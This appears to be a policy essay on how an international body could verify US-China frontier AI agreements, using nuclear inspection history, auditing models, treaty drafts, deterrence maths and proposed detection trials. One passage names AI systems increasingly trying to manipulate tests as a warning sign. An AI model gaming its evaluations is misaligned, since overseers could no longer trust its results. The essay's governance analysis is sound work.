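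Civilian use is the weakest of these as an argument against the IAEA, because nuclear inspectors have always dealt with reactors and enrichment plants that have civilian uses. The researchers contrast a chip cluster with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. The objection also depends on which commitment inspectors enforce. They can enforce a cap on compute by measuring a quantity, but a ban on "dangerous" models requires the kind of judgment that worries the researchers.

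Speed is a better reason. Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, but the IAEA's board did not approve a model for the additional protocol until 1997, and each state then had to accept it separately. Six years would span 3 to 12 of the AI cycles that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe.

Panda has also criticised the wider comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche, but he and McKeon think it offers useful guidance in some areas, including verification. The IAEA's history supports them in one respect. The agency opened in 1957 but was given the broad task of inspecting non-nuclear states only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. An AI organisation could likewise begin with modest duties and already have staff and laboratories when governments were ready to give it more.

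Private auditors could start soonest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies, and the White House Accord already promises auditors of some kind. One model under discussion in the United States is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to letting companies pay for their own credit ratings, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time.

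The same article raises a problem that FINRA has never faced, which is that examining a frontier AI company could produce information valuable to national security. For example, an auditor might find a way to steal a model, and foreign intelligence agencies would want to know it.

Auditors also can't settle doubts between rival countries. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that independent evaluators inside companies "solve the problem inside the lab, not between strategic rivals". Beijing has little reason to believe an auditor hired by an American company, and Washington would have little reason to believe one hired by a Chinese company.

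A verifying body could still use private auditors. It could accredit them, assign them to companies at random, pay them from a common fund and have its own staff repeat a share of the audits. If staff repeated 10% of the audits, an auditor who signed 20 false reports would have an 88% chance of being caught, assuming that a repeat audit always revealed a false report. The same organisation could also include inspections between rivals, and the most detailed draft agreement combines the two.

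### A council of two

Scher and colleagues would give the power to the United States and China, because no AI agreement could work without them. The two countries would initially make up an Executive Council, which would appoint a director general for four years, adopt and fund the budget, and approve challenge inspections. A Coalition Technical Body under the director general would do the daily work, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research and combining the information. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could later admit some of them as members.

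Every country would have 120 days to move its chip clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it would update every 90 days. Countries would announce each transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Because AI develops quickly, the director general could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

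For a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would show the Technical Body's staff all its code and data under supervision. A log would record the access, and inspectors could not take away any data or storage devices. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing before it began.

This arrangement requires very little trust because neither the United States nor China would have to accept a neutral expert's word. Each would keep its own inspectors and intelligence agencies, and the Technical Body would give both countries information about declared runs.

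The voting rules are less convincing. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. If the council must approve challenge inspections, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. Letting each member order a limited number of inspections alone could fix this. The veto should also apply only to the Technical Body's actions, not its findings.

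Written approval creates a different problem. An American or Chinese inspector could hold up a harmless medical project in the other country for months. Fear of retaliation might deter them, but requiring inspectors to decide by a deadline and give reasons would be safer.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite the three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA as a precedent. It lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

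### Why two rivals might accept it

Two law professors, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, published a more general case for such an agreement in November 2026. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* proposes an agreement on the process of developing and deploying frontier AI. Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain this process in ways that inspectors can verify, developers can report and independent auditors can check.

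A focus on process would cover promises that a chip count misses, such as testing a model before the company uses it internally. It would also require more access to companies' staff and records than a limit on chips would. This institutional design therefore complements the one from Scher and colleagues, which is built mainly around hardware and research.

Rational restraint depends on what each side believes about the other. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, thinks restraint makes sense only if each country is confident enough that its rival is also constrained. Perfect verification is impossible, in her view, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and costly enough that compliance becomes the better choice. A simple formula expresses the condition. Let *d* be the chance of detection,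 *L* the loss to a cheat who is caught, and *G* the gain to one who is not. Cheating doesn't pay when:

*d* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *G*

If inspectors catch nine violators in ten, the loss from being caught only has to exceed a ninth of the gain from cheating to deter a violation. If they catch one in five, it has to exceed four times the gain. A verifying body can raise the probability of detection, *d*, but only governments can impose the loss, *L*. If a government believes that a lead in AI would be permanent and decisive, the gain, *G*, may be so large that no penalty would deter it.

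Wagman would reduce the temptation by having both countries agree on when to slow down rather than on a permanent speed limit. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs appeared before safeguards were ready, both countries would pause specified steps. Satellites and meters could help detect a jump in chip use. The other signs appear mostly in companies' internal records, so the body would need people inside the companies.

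### Intelligence from states

Only intelligence agencies will know about some hidden sites, so a body that refused their help would miss violations. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, relied heavily on such help. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and several governments passed on tips. In 1995 tips and suppliers' sales records showed that Iraq had bought dozens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. That July Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents.

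UNSCOM also borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which kept paying them. From 1996 some teams carried radio scanners to overhear Iraqi guards moving material away before an inspection. UNSCOM's leaders approved this, but they needed foreign intelligence agencies to decode the recordings. The *Washington Post* reported in 1999 that American intelligence had also used equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system to listen to the Iraqi military for nearly three years without UNSCOM's knowledge.

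By then the inspections were over. UNSCOM's staff left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing, and Iraq never let them return. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, partly to protect what it was hiding, and the reports showed that the accusation was at least partly true.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with an organisation whose staff the UN employed and paid. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return. This rule makes it harder for a state to use inspectors as spies. It also gives governments less reason to share intelligence, because they never learn whether their tips were right.

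An AI body could adopt the one-way rule and treat intelligence only as a reason to look somewhere, so that no finding depends on evidence the accused state cannot examine. A small unit could receive the tips, record who supplied each one, and tell inspectors only which building to visit. The body could also draw on the OPCW's confidentiality rules, which classify information by sensitivity and allow the director general to discipline staff who leak and to lift their legal immunity.

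States can usually reject inspectors they distrust, because no rule can make an inspector forget what they have seen. But states can also abuse this right. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its permission for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

The draft by Scher and colleagues conflicts with the one-way rule because its Technical Body would pass information about declared runs to the US and Chinese governments. They also note that concentrating chips in known facilities makes them easier to monitor and to strike in a crisis, and they count this as an advantage because it would deter cheating. But it would also make governments more afraid of giving rivals a list of targets, a fear already visible in Iran's case. A government might declare its chips more readily if the body kept exact locations secret and told other governments only how many chips it had verified, but this would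 require trusting neutral experts, which Scher and colleagues try to avoid.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

AI quickly became a major subject at the United Nations. In the General Assembly's yearly debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge. That rationale would place AI within the Council's responsibility for international security.

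Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

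Governments were further apart. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, describes their positions. France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight. Russia said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

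Kratsios was repeating established policy. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Two days after the Council met, Gold contrasted President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position (*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg).

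China speaks more favorably of international rules. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But supporting oversight in principle does not mean China would admit foreign inspectors to its data centers. In the negotiations on the 1996 test ban, China resisted letting other states' intelligence trigger inspections, and the final treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to approve each inspection. China would probably want similar limits in an AI agreement.

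China and the US have made more progress with each other than at the UN. At a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same account from Beijing's side. For the channel to work, officials would have to agree on what to report and how quickly, which are also the first things a declaration has to specify, although the channel itself doesn't verify anything.

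Britain hopes to bring more countries together under a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November. Britain would pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The independent checks could become a verifying body's first task. But the G20 has no inspectors, and because it works by consensus, either the United States or China could weaken the text.

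A mandate from the Security Council is even less likely while the United States and Russia can veto it. Supporters could try the General Assembly, as Australia did in 1996 after one country blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in negotiations that required consensus. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) presents this as a success that could be repeated for AI. Australia's move produced a treaty text and a working network of monitoring stations, but the treaty is still not in force 30 years later, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

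### Steps that need no treaty

Researchers and willing governments can prepare much of the work in the meantime. Work on Krawec's public database of open-source information could begin immediately, and Epoch AI's list of data centers already provides part of it. The database would need money for analysts' salaries in addition to the roughly $900,000 a year for sharp images. It would give a future verifying body a record of which large sites existed before an agreement, when their owners had less reason to hide them.

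The Lowy Institute article proposes a verification research programme in Australia. The government's nuclear and chemical safeguards office and its AI Safety Institute would define the programme jointly, and universities, start-ups and data center operators could take part. Australia has 160 data centers and 90 more in development, so engineers could install monitoring equipment in some of the new ones during construction, with the owners' consent. Experiments could then show whether power readings still distinguish training from other work in a busy commercial building. The article does not give a cost for the programme. For scale, the AI Safety Institute's whole budget is $29.9 million over four years.

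The paper argues that Australia is suitable because it has no frontier AI developers, and so has no companies to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It acknowledges that Australia's alliance with the United States would make Beijing cautious. A programme run jointly with a country that has closer ties to China would be more persuasive to Beijing.

Panda and McKeon propose an expert exchange on verification and advise doing technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. There are good precedents in nuclear history. A group of government scientists began meeting in Geneva in 1976 to plan a worldwide exchange of seismic data and tested it repeatedly from 1984, long before negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban opened in 1994. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American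 seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

An exchange on AI would cost little beyond salaries and travel. American and Chinese engineers could draft a common definition of a training run, compare methods for counting chips, and list the measurements each government would never allow. They would have to avoid export-controlled technology, and both governments might suspect them of passing on secrets, so the first meetings should use only published designs and older chips.

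Joint trials would produce the strongest evidence. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion at each country's test site, using their own methods side by side. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, partly because the United States doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. The trials helped the two sides agree on how to measure explosions, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

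An AI trial could take place in a third country, on rented chips that hold no secrets. One team would run permitted work every day and secretly add a prohibited training run on some days, while a second team tried to detect it from meters and network taps. If the second team caught all of 29 hidden runs, the organisers could say with 95% confidence that the method detects at least 90% of runs like those (0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 5%). On 1,000 H100s at an assumed $2 an hour per chip, 29 days of hidden runs would cost about $1.4 million. The teams would need a similar number of days without hidden runs to measure false alarms. If the second team caught only 18 of 20 hidden runs, the true detection rate could be from about 68% to 99%, and the engineers would need to find out how it missed the other two.
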